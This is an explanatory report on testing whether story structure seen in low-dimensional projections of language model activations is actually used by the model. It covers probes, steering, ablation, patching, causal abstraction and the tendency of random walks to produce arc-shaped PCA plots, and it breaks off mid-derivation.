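# Mechanistic validation of story structure found in low-dimensional projections of language model activations

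## Activations, projections, probes and interventions

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside such networks. Some of this research visualizes a network's internal states. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), mentions an early example from 1991, in which Elman tracked the states of a small network word by word through a sentence. Researchers now do the same with far larger models and whole stories, and some report that the path these states trace rises and falls with the plot.

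In one example from *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), the researchers ran an eleven-sentence story through Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. In the story, a boy named Samuel finds an old lantern in a park, falls down a hole into a strange underground world, hears cries for help and frees a group of frightened creatures from a cave. The researchers recorded the model's internal state after each sentence and reduced these states to a path on a plot. The path begins in a region of happy sentences, moves towards a region of sad and fearful ones, and returns to the happy region at the rescue.

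The plot cannot show whether the model computes with that path, because it would look the same either way. Later stages of the model may use the story's position on the path and predict different words because of it. Or sentences about falling into a hole and sentences about a rescue may simply produce different activations, which the plotting method spreads out, while nothing in the model depends on where a sentence lands.

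This report uses the term *latent narrative finding*, which is not standard in the field, for a claim that a model's activations (its internal numbers, explained below) carry structure about a story that nobody asked the model to state. The structure may concern the story's emotional course, the events to come, how narrative the text is, or what the characters believe. If a researcher asks a chatbot to rate the sadness of a story and it answers 7 out of 10, that is a finding about its output, not a latent narrative finding. Bigelow and colleagues, by contrast, collected activations by giving the model only the raw text of each story, with no mention of any emotion.

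### From a story to a set of vectors

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through 32 *layers* in this model. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. An *activation* is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer.

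Layers do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ

The running vector h is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. At any depth, the stream therefore equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. What one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

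Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the last token of a sentence (usually a full stop) can hold information about everything in the story up to that point. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole activation space, along with the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason to expect any one of the 4,096 entries to have a meaning on its own. Researchers look instead for *directions*, which are weighted combinations of all the entries.

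To collect one vector per sentence, a researcher feeds the model the story up to the end of the first sentence and saves the last token's activation at a chosen layer. She then does the same with the story up to the end of the second sentence, and so on. The lantern story yields eleven vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Bigelow and colleagues built their data this way from 2,500 short synthetic stories and kept another 500 for testing.

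*Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, also used Llama 3.1 8B, but it averaged each short story's activations from token position 50 onward to get one vector for the whole text. Averaging reduces the influence of any single token, but it also removes the order of events, so the resulting vector cannot show a path. Studies also differ in which layer they use. The testimony study used layer 21, while Bigelow and colleagues used layer 9 for their steering experiments because their probes worked about as well there as anywhere. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), which maps emotions in two open models, picked the layer where its measure of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) was highest. A plot from a layer selected for its emotional structure will show more of that structure than a plot from a typical layer.

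### From vectors to a picture

People cannot visualize 4,096 dimensions directly, so a *low-dimensional projection* maps each vector to two or three coordinates. Two methods produce most of the plots in this literature.

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) looks for the directions along which the data vary most. It first finds the direction u₁, of length 1, for which the values u₁·h have the largest variance across all the recorded vectors. The dot stands for the dot product: multiply matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results, which gives the extent of h along u₁. The method then finds u₂, the direction of greatest variance among all those at right angles to u₁. If m is the average of all the vectors, each activation lands on the plot at

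x = u₁·(h − m),  y = u₂·(h − m)

PCA is linear, so a straight line in the original space stays straight in the plot (or shrinks to a point). It discards everything outside the chosen directions, so a two-dimensional plot of Llama's activations drops the 4,094 dimensions along which the data vary least. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) point out in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* that PCA assumes variance corresponds to meaningful structure, and that this assumption can fail.

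If activations vary twenty times as much with sentence length as with whether the hero is in danger, a PCA plot will show length and hide danger. Yet a later layer can still depend heavily on the "danger" direction if it multiplies that direction by a large weight. Ning and colleagues ran into a related problem. In both GPT-2 and LLaMa, the first token of a text has an activation vector so long that it can obscure the structure among all the others, and they often had to leave it out or rescale every vector to the same length. A direction with high variance may also encode something other than what the researcher is looking for. When Bigelow and colleagues coloured a PCA plot of their activations by sentence number, they found that the plot reflected progress through the story as well as emotion.

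*Uniform manifold approximation and projection* (UMAP) builds a graph by linking each vector to its nearest neighbours in the original space, then arranges the points in two or three dimensions so that linked points stay close together. The map need not be linear, so UMAP can lay out a curved surface that PCA would squash. It is also good at revealing clusters. *Priors in Time* (2025) used three-dimensional UMAP on the activations of Gemma and Llama models on very short stories.

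UMAP does not reliably preserve large-scale geometry. The distance between two distant clusters, the length of a path and the sharpness of its bends may reflect the layout procedure as much as the model. Ning and colleagues therefore switched to PCA to study the shape that token positions trace out. UMAP is also partly random and depends on settings such as the number of neighbours. When Ning and colleagues repeated their UMAP plots, the outputs of attention blocks and MLPs separated every time, but in three of the six LLaMa plots they display, a few outliers squeezed the remaining points into a smaller area.

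Their result suggests that a UMAP plot of a story can provide evidence that happy and sad sentences fall into separate groups, because UMAP is built to preserve neighbourhoods. The claim that a story follows an arc is about shape and needs more evidence than a UMAP plot can give, especially since projections can produce smooth curves from data that contain no story.

### Probes and interventions

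A *probe* replaces the eye with a measurement. It is a small model that predicts some property from an activation, and in most of this work it is linear:

prediction = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The researcher gathers activations for which the property is already known, such as the sadness of each sentence on a scale from 0 to 1, and fits w and b to make the predictions as close as possible to the known values. She then tests the probe on stories not used in the fitting. Unlike PCA, a probe is fitted to labels, so it can find a direction that predicts sadness well even if that direction accounts for very little of the variance. Without labels, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns many directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Each of these directions is called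 an *SAE feature*.

Probing doesn't change what the model computes, so it can't show whether the model's output depends on a direction. To test that, a researcher has to change activations along the direction while the model runs and observe the output.

*Steering* adds a vector:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v points towards the property of interest, and the number α sets how far the activation moves in that direction. A common choice for v is the difference in means, which is the average activation over happy passages minus the average over sad ones. Another is the weights w of a probe, scaled to length 1. All later layers then use h′ in place of h. If the model then rates the story as happier, or continues it more cheerfully, the added vector has had an effect.

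The intervention's effect has to appear in the model's behaviour, not only in the probe's prediction. For h′, that prediction is (w·h + b) + α(w·v), so predicted happiness rises whenever v points even partly along w. This would happen even if the rest of the model ignored the direction entirely. A real change in output still doesn't show how the change came about. Barez and colleagues caution that an added vector may affect several features at once or produce the expected behaviour through pathways that the model does not normally use.

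*Ablation* removes something instead. For a direction w of length 1, the formula is

h′ = h − (h·w)w

The term h·w measures how much of the activation lies along w, and the formula subtracts that amount. Afterwards w·h′ equals zero for every token, while everything at right angles to w stays the same. Researchers also ablate larger pieces, such as a whole attention head (one of the parallel units inside an attention block), or switch off a single SAE feature. The reasoning is the same as in a lesion study in neurology. If the model uses a direction to track a story's mood, removing that direction should make it worse at tasks that require the mood, but it should do about as well as before at everything else. However, zero may be an unusual value. If activations normally measure around 5 along w, ablation moves all of them to a value the model rarely produces, and performance may suffer more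 because later layers receive unusual input than because information was lost.

*Patching*, also known as an interchange intervention, avoids some of this because it inserts a value that the model itself has computed. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the patch takes place in a third run of the model. The first two runs process input A and input B and store the activations. The third processes A again, except that at one layer and one token the researcher makes a replacement:

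h from input A → h from input B

Suppose that story A ends with the creatures free and that story B is identical up to one sentence, in which the cave collapses. If the patch makes the model continue story A as though the cave had collapsed, then the patched activation carried that difference and later layers acted on it. A full patch swaps all 4,096 numbers, so it says where the information sits but not in which direction. A narrower version swaps only the part along w:

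h′ = h_A + ((h_B − h_A)·w)w

This changes the activation from A to match B's value along w and leaves the rest unchanged. It is the more demanding test for a latent narrative finding, because such findings usually concern a particular direction or plane, not the whole activation.

### Present, decodable, used

Structure is *present* when activations vary systematically with some property of the story, as they do in the lantern plot. Information about that property is *decodable* when a probe can predict the property from activations it was not trained on. The information is *used* when later computations take it as input and the model's output depends on it.

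Decoding a property from a model's activations is only weak evidence that the model computes or uses that property. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the input constrains every activation in a deterministic model, so hidden states hold no knowledge that was absent from the text. A story in which a boy falls into a hole already contains the words "fell" and "dark". Some trace of those words should survive in an activation vector of 4,096 numbers, and a probe may be able to detect sadness by combining such traces even if the model never combines them. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this possibility on models trained for language tasks. Its probes reliably recovered linguistic properties that the models could not use to perform the task.

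*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes all the information an observer can decode from a system from the information that later stages of the system decode, and gives an example from human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how people categorise the object.

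For the lantern story, a plot is evidence that the model's activations vary with the mood of the text, and an accurate probe is evidence that the mood can be recovered from them. Neither shows that Llama needs the path to continue the story or to answer a question about it. *Mechanistic validation* means evidence that the model computes with the structure. It requires that interventions on the structure have specific effects that the researchers predicted, and that the researchers know which parts of the model write the structure and which parts read it.

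## What evidence shows that a model uses a structure

Several tests give stronger evidence than a plot of the projection. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, judged by how many rival explanations each rules out, and uses the lantern story as the example.

| Test | Positive result for the lantern story | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | The path bends towards the sad sentences at the fall and returns at the rescue | Whether the shape comes from the model, the text or the plotting method |
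| Probe with controls | A probe predicts each sentence's mood better than a classifier that sees only the words | Whether any later layer depends on this information |
| Steering | Adding a "happy" vector makes the continuation more cheerful | Whether the model normally produces cheerful text this way |
| Ablation | Removing the mood direction spoils the mood of the continuation but not its grammar or facts | Whether the model needs the direction on other texts |
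| Patching | Inserting another story's mood value produces the continuation that the researchers predicted | Whether the model itself uses the direction they swapped |
| Tracing | The researchers find the components that write the direction and those that read it | Whether other routes exist |
| Replication | The results hold for new stories and other models | What happens outside the range tested |

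The order is only a guide. A well-controlled ablation can be better evidence than a careless patch.

### Controls for probes

A probe is itself trained, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned more than what the activations contain. Much of the work on this problem dates from 2019 to 2021 and concerns models that are now obsolete, but its controls are still in use. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on the language model ELMo to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. They then built a *control task* by giving each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always have tag 17. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well only by memorising each word's tag.

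*Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% on real tags but also 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second, but 5.4 points less selective.

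Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) noted that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. Most latent narrative findings concern sentences or longer passages. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses an adapted control that could also work for stories. Its probes predict whether patching in a state from a given point in a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early points succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

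A probe trained to detect sadness in stories can score better by detecting position in the story, because many stories get sadder in the middle and happier at the end. To check, a researcher could shuffle the sadness scores among all the fourth sentences, all the fifth sentences and so on, then retrain the probe. If the retrained probe does just as well, the original was detecting position.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that activations cannot contain the answers to a random task. Each random tag depends on the word, and activations encode words. The paper's method reached 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones, even though other evidence suggested that the method was highly selective.

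A *text-only baseline* tests whether the wording alone predicts the property. The researcher trains a second classifier on simple features of the text, such as word counts, and measures how much accuracy the activations add. If word counts predict the mood of the lantern story's sentences as well as Llama's activations do, the probe is not evidence that Llama has computed anything about mood. Belinkov also describes baselines that use the same network with random weights, and probes can still decode a good deal from these.

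*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) sets out conditions for a fair baseline. It studies a model trained on short programs that move a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. The training text includes the robot's first and last grids but never those in between, which a probe tries to decode. For the baseline, the researchers give the same commands different meanings and train a probe to decode the grids that would result. If this alternative task is at least as easy for a probe, and the real grids are still decoded more accurately, the model must have learned something about them. The method requires researchers to know how the text would have looked under different rules. They can know this for a robot on a grid, but nobody has such rules for the mood of a story.

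Even with perfect controls, a probe cannot show that a model uses a structure, because the probe's score does not involve the model's own predictions, as Belinkov points out. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a small model that used only one of its three decodable variables.

### Adding and removing a direction

Steering can show that adding a vector in a given direction is *sufficient* to change the output, but only for the prompts, layer and token tested. The effect depends heavily on the layer and token. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) gave three models calendar problems, such as which month comes four months after May. A vector that changed the starting month worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. A vector that changed the answer, added at the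 last token, worked mainly in the last third.

A failed steering experiment at one layer therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the information. Success in a late layer is also inconclusive, because a "happy" vector added there may only make words like "smiled" more likely, without changing anything the model has computed about the story.

Ablation tests whether a direction is *necessary*, at least for the texts in the experiment. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) combined it systematically with probing. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none could beat guessing the most common label. Then they ran the rest of the model on the edited activations. Because any large deletion does some damage, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In another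 test, they gave the model the removed property back as an extra input and retrained its final step. If performance recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the damage.

The model was BERT, which predicts words from their context. With all the words visible, removing coarse part-of-speech information cut its accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing information at random left it at 89.7%. A probe could decode where phrases begin with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing, yet removing that information left BERT's accuracy practically unchanged, at 94.2% compared with 94.0% before. Across the six properties in the study, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe decoded a property and how much removing it reduced BERT's accuracy.

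Their controls also show that a large drop in accuracy can mean little. To remove grammatical dependency labels, they had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 directions, which lowered accuracy to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%. The result for phrase boundaries is also limited, because it concerned only the last layer. When the researchers hid the target word and removed the same information in the middle layers, they found a small loss.

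Many studies ablate a single direction. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested what this removes, mostly in small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang deleted the probe's direction and trained a new probe on the altered activations. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. Because the information was still present elsewhere in the vector, the model's performance after the deletion could not show whether the model depended on it. When Jiang removed directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their original accuracy, while random removals of the same size reduced accuracy by less than 3%. Refitting requires training only one extra probe, so any study that ablates a story direction can include this check.

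### A model with two activations

A toy model with only two activations is enough to show how these tests can mislead. Let x be the mood of a sentence, +1 for happy and −1 for sad, and suppose the model stores it twice:

h = (h₁, h₂) = (x, x)

Every sentence then lands on the diagonal of a plot. The first principal component, u = (1, 1)/√2, holds all the variance, so the perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, holds none.

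Suppose that the output depends only on the first activation:

output = h₁

A probe on h₂ predicts the mood perfectly, but ablating h₂ gives (x, 0) and leaves the output as it was. The tests have worked so far: the information in h₂ is decodable and unused. A researcher who starts from a PCA plot, however, will test the diagonal u. Her results are:

- steering: h′ = (x + α/√2, x + α/√2), so the output becomes x + α/√2
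- ablation: h′ = (0, 0), so the output becomes 0
- patching from sentence B into sentence A: h′ = (x_B, x_B), so the output becomes x_B

The diagonal passes all three tests. She can rightly conclude that the model uses mood at this layer, but she would be wrong to conclude that it reads mood from the diagonal, because h₂ contributes nothing to the output. To find this out, she has to intervene on h₁ and h₂ separately or look at the output weights, which are 1 for h₁ and 0 for h₂.

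The mistake matters when the two activations differ. Suppose h₁ tracks what is actually happening, h₂ tracks cheerful words, and the two differ only in ironic passages. In such a passage, h might be (−1, 1). The researcher's diagonal gives 0, a neutral mood, while the model's output is −1.

Now suppose instead that the output depends on the difference:

output = h₁ − h₂ = x − x = 0

The plot looks the same, with happy sentences at one end of the diagonal and sad ones at the other. Steering along u adds the same amount to both activations, so the amounts cancel and the output stays at 0. Ablating u doesn't change the output either, even though all the variance is along u. Only the direction (1, −1)/√2 could affect the output, but the activations never vary along it, so PCA would discard it.

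Steering h₁ alone does change the output of this second model, from 0 to α. Patching h₁ alone from B into A changes it to x_B − x_A. The researcher then sees an effect of mood, although the output depends on mood only when somebody intervenes.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe this trap in general form. A misleading direction can combine a *disconnected* part, which varies with the property but can't affect the output, and a *dormant* part, which can affect the output but normally doesn't vary:

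v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant)/√2

In the toy model, the disconnected part is (1, 1)/√2 and the dormant part is (1, −1)/√2. The formula gives v = (1, 0), which is the first activation. A patch along v uses the variation in the disconnected part to switch on the dormant one. Makelov and colleagues also found such directions in the MLP layers of real language models, and they argue that patches in the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

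### Causal abstraction

The strictest formal version of the standard is *causal abstraction*, whose theory *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out. A researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that she thinks the model carries out, for example:

story so far → mood M and situation S → next sentence

She then proposes an *alignment* between the algorithm's variables and parts of the network. M might correspond to the activation along a direction w at layer 9. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if every intervention on its variables has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network.

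The usual test is the interchange intervention, which is patching with a prediction made in advance. For example, the base could be the lantern story at the moment of rescue, and the source a story about a dying dog. In the algorithm, the researcher replaces the base's M with the source's M and leaves S unchanged, so the next sentence should be a sad one about Samuel and the creatures. In the network, she replaces the base's value along w with the source's. A sad continuation set in the cave matches the prediction. If a dog appears, the patch transferred more than mood. If the story continues happily, the model doesn't use w as she supposed.

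*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines a score for this, *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA):

IIA = swaps in which network and algorithm give the same output / all swaps

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* explains that perfect agreement is rare in large models, so researchers usually aim for an approximate abstraction. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how close the abstraction comes to perfect agreement.

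IIA counts only outputs that match the prediction. Counting every changed output would be more lenient, as an experiment on emotion in speech models shows. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026), researchers replaced the part of the activation most closely tied to the model's answer with the matching part from another recording. This changed answers more than a random replacement did in all ten combinations of model and dataset, but it moved answers significantly towards the other recording in only eight.

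A high IIA is also weak evidence if the alignment is too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, alignments of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm. They reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, in a task that asks which of two people in a sentence receives something. These models couldn't do the task at all, so the high IIA must have come from the alignment, much as a powerful probe can memorise random tags. Limiting alignments to linear maps avoids the problem, but only by assuming that the network encodes the variable linearly.

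Even a linear alignment may not be unique. In the first version of the toy model, aligning mood with either h₁ or the diagonal gives an IIA of 100%.

### Tracing and replication

To decide between such alignments, researchers have to find out where a direction gets its value and what depends on it. The residual stream makes the first half fairly easy. Since the stream is a sum, its value along w at layer ℓ splits exactly into contributions from the layers up to that point:

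w·h(ℓ) = w·h(0) + Σ w·(attention output of layer k) + Σ w·(MLP output of layer k), for k = 1 to ℓ

The researcher can find which layers write the mood and ablate them to check that the value disappears. To find the components that read it, she looks for later heads and MLPs whose input weights pick up w, and patches w for one at a time while the others receive the original value. In a large model, many components may each contribute a little, and others can compensate for a missing one. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which normally inactive components took over after an ablation.

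A mechanism traced in one set of texts may not work the same way in others. In the BERT study by Elazar and colleagues, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12 when the word to be predicted was hidden, but at layer 11 when it was visible. A direction found in short synthetic stories could likewise play a different role in a novel. A result for one trained model also has to be tested in others of the same design before it can be extended to them.

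### Unstated assumptions

In the first toy model, interventions along the diagonal give the same results whether the output depends on h₁, on h₂ or on their average. To name one of these as the mechanism, a researcher has to assume something that the experiment doesn't test. Economists call these *identification assumptions* and expect papers to state them. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that mechanistic interpretability papers should do the same whenever they make causal claims.

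An initial audit covered ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing, chosen deliberately rather than at random and all coded by one person. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some in passing. None included a test that could have shown its assumptions to be false, but three partly analyzed what would happen if the assumptions failed. Five papers treated a validation score, such as the size of a patching effect, as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three more did so in part. The remaining two were critiques of methods, one of them by Makelov, Lange and Nanda.

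In a second audit, two people independently coded thirty papers. Again, no paper had a dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 relied on validation scores in this way, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. One author also coded twenty of the thirty alone and found that 16 did so.

The second audit is weaker than its size suggests. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and abstracts don't show which sections a paper contains, so the zero out of thirty adds little to the zero out of ten. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu accept that their samples cannot show how common the problem is. Their argument rests more on the assumptions themselves, which the next table applies to a study of mood in stories.

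| Method | Assumption | What it means for a study of mood |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Circuit completeness | The patched components include every route from mood to output |
| | Pathway exclusivity | The patch doesn't switch on a dormant route |
| | Metric sufficiency | The score, such as the share of cheerful words, captures the effect in question |
| SAEs | Dictionary basis recoverability | The features are the model's own directions, not an arbitrary rotation of them |
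| | Feature atomicity | A "sadness" feature doesn't split into simpler ones |
| | Monosemanticity | The feature stands for sadness alone |
| | Feature completeness | The SAE captures every feature that affects the output |
| Probing with ablation | Causal locality | Mood sits in a few neurons or a small subspace |
| | Intervention completeness | The ablation removes all the information about mood |
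| | Behavioural sufficiency | The change in behaviour reflects the loss of mood and not other damage |

Some of these assumptions have already failed in practice. Jiang's refitted probes contradict intervention completeness for single directions. Lin and Liu also cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the larger SAE's features were missing from the smaller one. An SAE's features therefore depend partly on its size, which makes it harder to treat those features as the model's own units.

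Lin and Liu want authors to number their assumptions, give a test or finding that would count against each one, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed. They concede that such sections could become boilerplate, and they exempt papers that make no causal claim.

### When decoding is enough

Much useful work doesn't require evidence that the model uses a structure. A publisher that wants to flag manuscripts that turn dark halfway through can use a probe on Llama's activations if the probe is accurate on new manuscripts, whether or not Llama uses the same direction to predict words. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives privacy as another example. If a speech model's activations reveal who is speaking, anyone with access to them can identify the speaker, even if the model never uses that information.

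Exploration also requires less evidence. Plots and probes are quick to run, and they can help researchers choose which of thousands of directions to examine with more demanding causal tests. They have sometimes been useful without such tests. Belinkov describes how probing and other methods had suggested that lower layers deal mainly with local patterns in a text. Cao and colleagues then built a question-answering system whose lower layers process the question and the passage separately.

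But a probe that relies on a correlation can fail when the correlation doesn't hold, as in the ironic passage of the toy model. The publisher would also have to test the probe on ironic manuscripts and any other kind missing from the training stories.

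## Story shapes that a projection can create by itself

A path on a projection can look like a plot arc even when the underlying data are random. Researchers were already arguing about this in response to a study of books, before anyone plotted large language models' activations on stories.

### Six arcs in fiction

The novelist Kurt Vonnegut claimed that stories have simple shapes that one could feed into a computer. Reagan, Mitchell and colleagues (2016) tried this in *The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes*, using English fiction from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They slid a window of 10,000 words through each book and scored the words in each window using a dictionary of happiness ratings, which produced a curve of rising and falling mood for each book.

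Reagan and colleagues then applied singular value decomposition (SVD), the calculation behind PCA, to all the curves together. SVD finds a few basic curves, or *modes*, whose weighted sums come as close as possible to the books' curves. Weights can be negative, so each mode can also appear upside down. The first three modes and their upside-down versions are the six arcs, which range from "rags to riches" (a steady rise) to "Oedipus" (fall, rise, fall). In the preprint, which used 1,737 books, they reported that the first mode accounted for 30% of the variance and the first twelve for 80%. Two clustering methods gave broadly similar shapes.

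As a check, they shuffled the words of every book and repeated the analysis. The "word salad" curves had only 45% of the variance of the real ones, and their modes were less orderly. *Three Stage Narrative Analysis; Plot-Sentiment Breakdown, Structure Learning and Concept Detection* (2025) still presents the six arcs as background.

Some early criticism concerned the choice of books. Schmidt, in *plot arceology emotion and tension*, estimated that only about 40% of the texts matched Reagan and colleagues' description. The preprint's best examples of its arcs included the Yoga Sutras of Patanjali and a treatise on the metaphysics of morals. The published version narrowed the collection to 1,327 books that the Library of Congress classes as English fiction.

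A cleaner collection does not answer the objection Enderle raised in *A Plot of Brownian Noise* (2016). He replaced the books with 2,000 random walks, which are curves where each value equals the previous one plus an independent random step, so nobody can predict whether the curve will go up or down next. SVD of these walks produced almost the same smooth waves that Reagan and colleagues had found in books. Clustering the walks also gave similar shapes, although they changed a little from run to run.

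Enderle then divided the walks by ten, which reduced their variance and the distances between their clusters, much as had happened with word salad. This part of his argument is weaker. Dividing every curve by the same number cannot change a mode's share of the variance, so it doesn't explain why rapid waves appeared earlier among the modes of word salad than among those of real books.

To see what SVD would show if stories had real arcs, he also made three fixed curves, added random walks to copies of them, and ran SVD on 2,000 of the results. The individual curves looked like plain random walks by eye, but the modes were visibly less regular than the clean waves in the study of books. So if fiction has a few basic arcs, they are probably almost pure waves themselves.

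Smoothing might have produced the waves, because overlapping windows share words and so have similar scores. Enderle therefore did not claim to have shown that the mood of a novel is a random walk. To test the effect of smoothing, he applied it to pure noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. With a window half as long as the series, the modes looked just like those of random walks. With a window a fifth as long, only the first six of twelve did. He thought the average book probably ran to at least 50,000 words, which would make the 10,000-word window about a fifth of the book's length or less.

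The published version of the study, which came out after Enderle's notebook and does not name him, rejects random walks as a comparison. Reagan and colleagues argue that the right comparison is written text without a coherent plot. They kept the word salad and added nonsense text generated from each book's word sequences.

This reply does not answer the objection. Shuffling the words removes every resemblance between one passage and the next. If real books score higher than shuffled ones, that shows neighbouring passages tend to have similar moods, which is also true of a random walk. Showing that particular shapes are favoured in books would have required a comparison that keeps the resemblance between neighbouring passages and removes only the plot.

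Schmidt (2016), in *The efficient plots hypothesis*, found Enderle's case fairly persuasive and suggested that plots might look random because readers would get bored if they could tell whether the next pages would be happier or sadder. He proposed testing this by asking readers to predict the mood of the next five pages. Ted Underwood bet against the hypothesis in the comments. If Schmidt is right, the claim that fiction prefers six shapes would fail, but the low points in a book's curve could still be real.

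### Why random walks turn into arcs

A story of three sentences already shows the effect. Suppose that the activation moves one unit in some direction after the first sentence, and one unit in an unrelated direction, at right angles, after the second:

(0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1)

PCA gives these points the following coordinates:

- first component: −0.71, 0, 0.71
- second component: −0.24, 0.47, −0.24

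The first coordinate rises steadily while the second rises and then falls, so the plot shows a return even though nothing in the two steps corresponds to one.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the general case. A random walk in many dimensions follows the rule

x_t = x_(t−1) + ξ_t

where ξ_t is a random step with an average of zero. If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost exactly at right angles to each other. Let each have length 1. The positions after s and t steps then have in common only the steps that both include, so

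x_s · x_t ≈ the smaller of s and t

The random directions have dropped out of this formula. Since a PCA plot depends only on the dot products between points, every such walk produces nearly the same plot, up to mirror images. After n steps, the coordinate on component k is

(a constant / k) × cos(πkt/n)

and the component's share of the variance is

6 / (π²k²)

The 6/π² appears because the shares must add up to 1, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The first three cosines and their mirror images have the shapes of the six arcs:

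| Component | Shape | Mirror image | Share of variance in a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rise ("rags to riches") | Fall ("tragedy") | 60.8% |
| 2 | Fall, rise ("man in a hole") | Rise, fall ("Icarus") | 15.2% |
| 3 | Rise, fall, rise ("Cinderella") | Fall, rise, fall ("Oedipus") | 6.8% |

The match arises because both datasets are sets of curves. Reagan and colleagues had one curve for each book, and a single path through activation space has one curve for each dimension. A table of 1,737 random mood curves is mathematically the same as one random walk in 1,737 dimensions.

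The first mode explains 30% of the variance, half of what it would explain for a pure random walk. The two figures may measure variance differently, but if they are comparable, the mood curves of books are less smooth than random walks, perhaps because they contain extra noise.

Plotted against each other, the first two components make an arc. If x = A cos(πt/n) and y = (A/2) cos(2πt/n), then

y = x²/A − A/2

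This path is a parabola that starts at one upper corner, sinks to the bottom at the halfway point and climbs to the other corner. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked their formula on a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match. The formula holds for steps drawn from any distribution, not just a bell curve, if its average is zero, its variance is finite and it varies in many more dimensions than the walk has steps.

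The effect can appear in a story of eleven sentences. For eleven points joined by equal steps at right angles to one another, the first three components capture 62%, 16% and 7% of the variance. A random walk of this length would therefore produce a path that bends once, with two components capturing 78% of the variance, so these two results don't distinguish a story's path from a random walk.

Activations might not wander freely, though. They might tend to return to a typical value, as in

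x_t = (1 − α)x_(t−1) + ξ_t

where α sets the strength of the pull. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that a path that starts near this typical value behaves like a random walk for roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps. That is about 50 steps for α = 0.01 but only 5 for α = 0.1. The arc is therefore a greater danger in short stories than in long ones, where a strong pull has time to break it up.

Other processes can produce similar waves. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example from neuroscience in which every neuron responds with the same bump of activity but at a slightly different time. A small delay τ turns the bump z(t) into approximately

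z(t) + τ z′(t)

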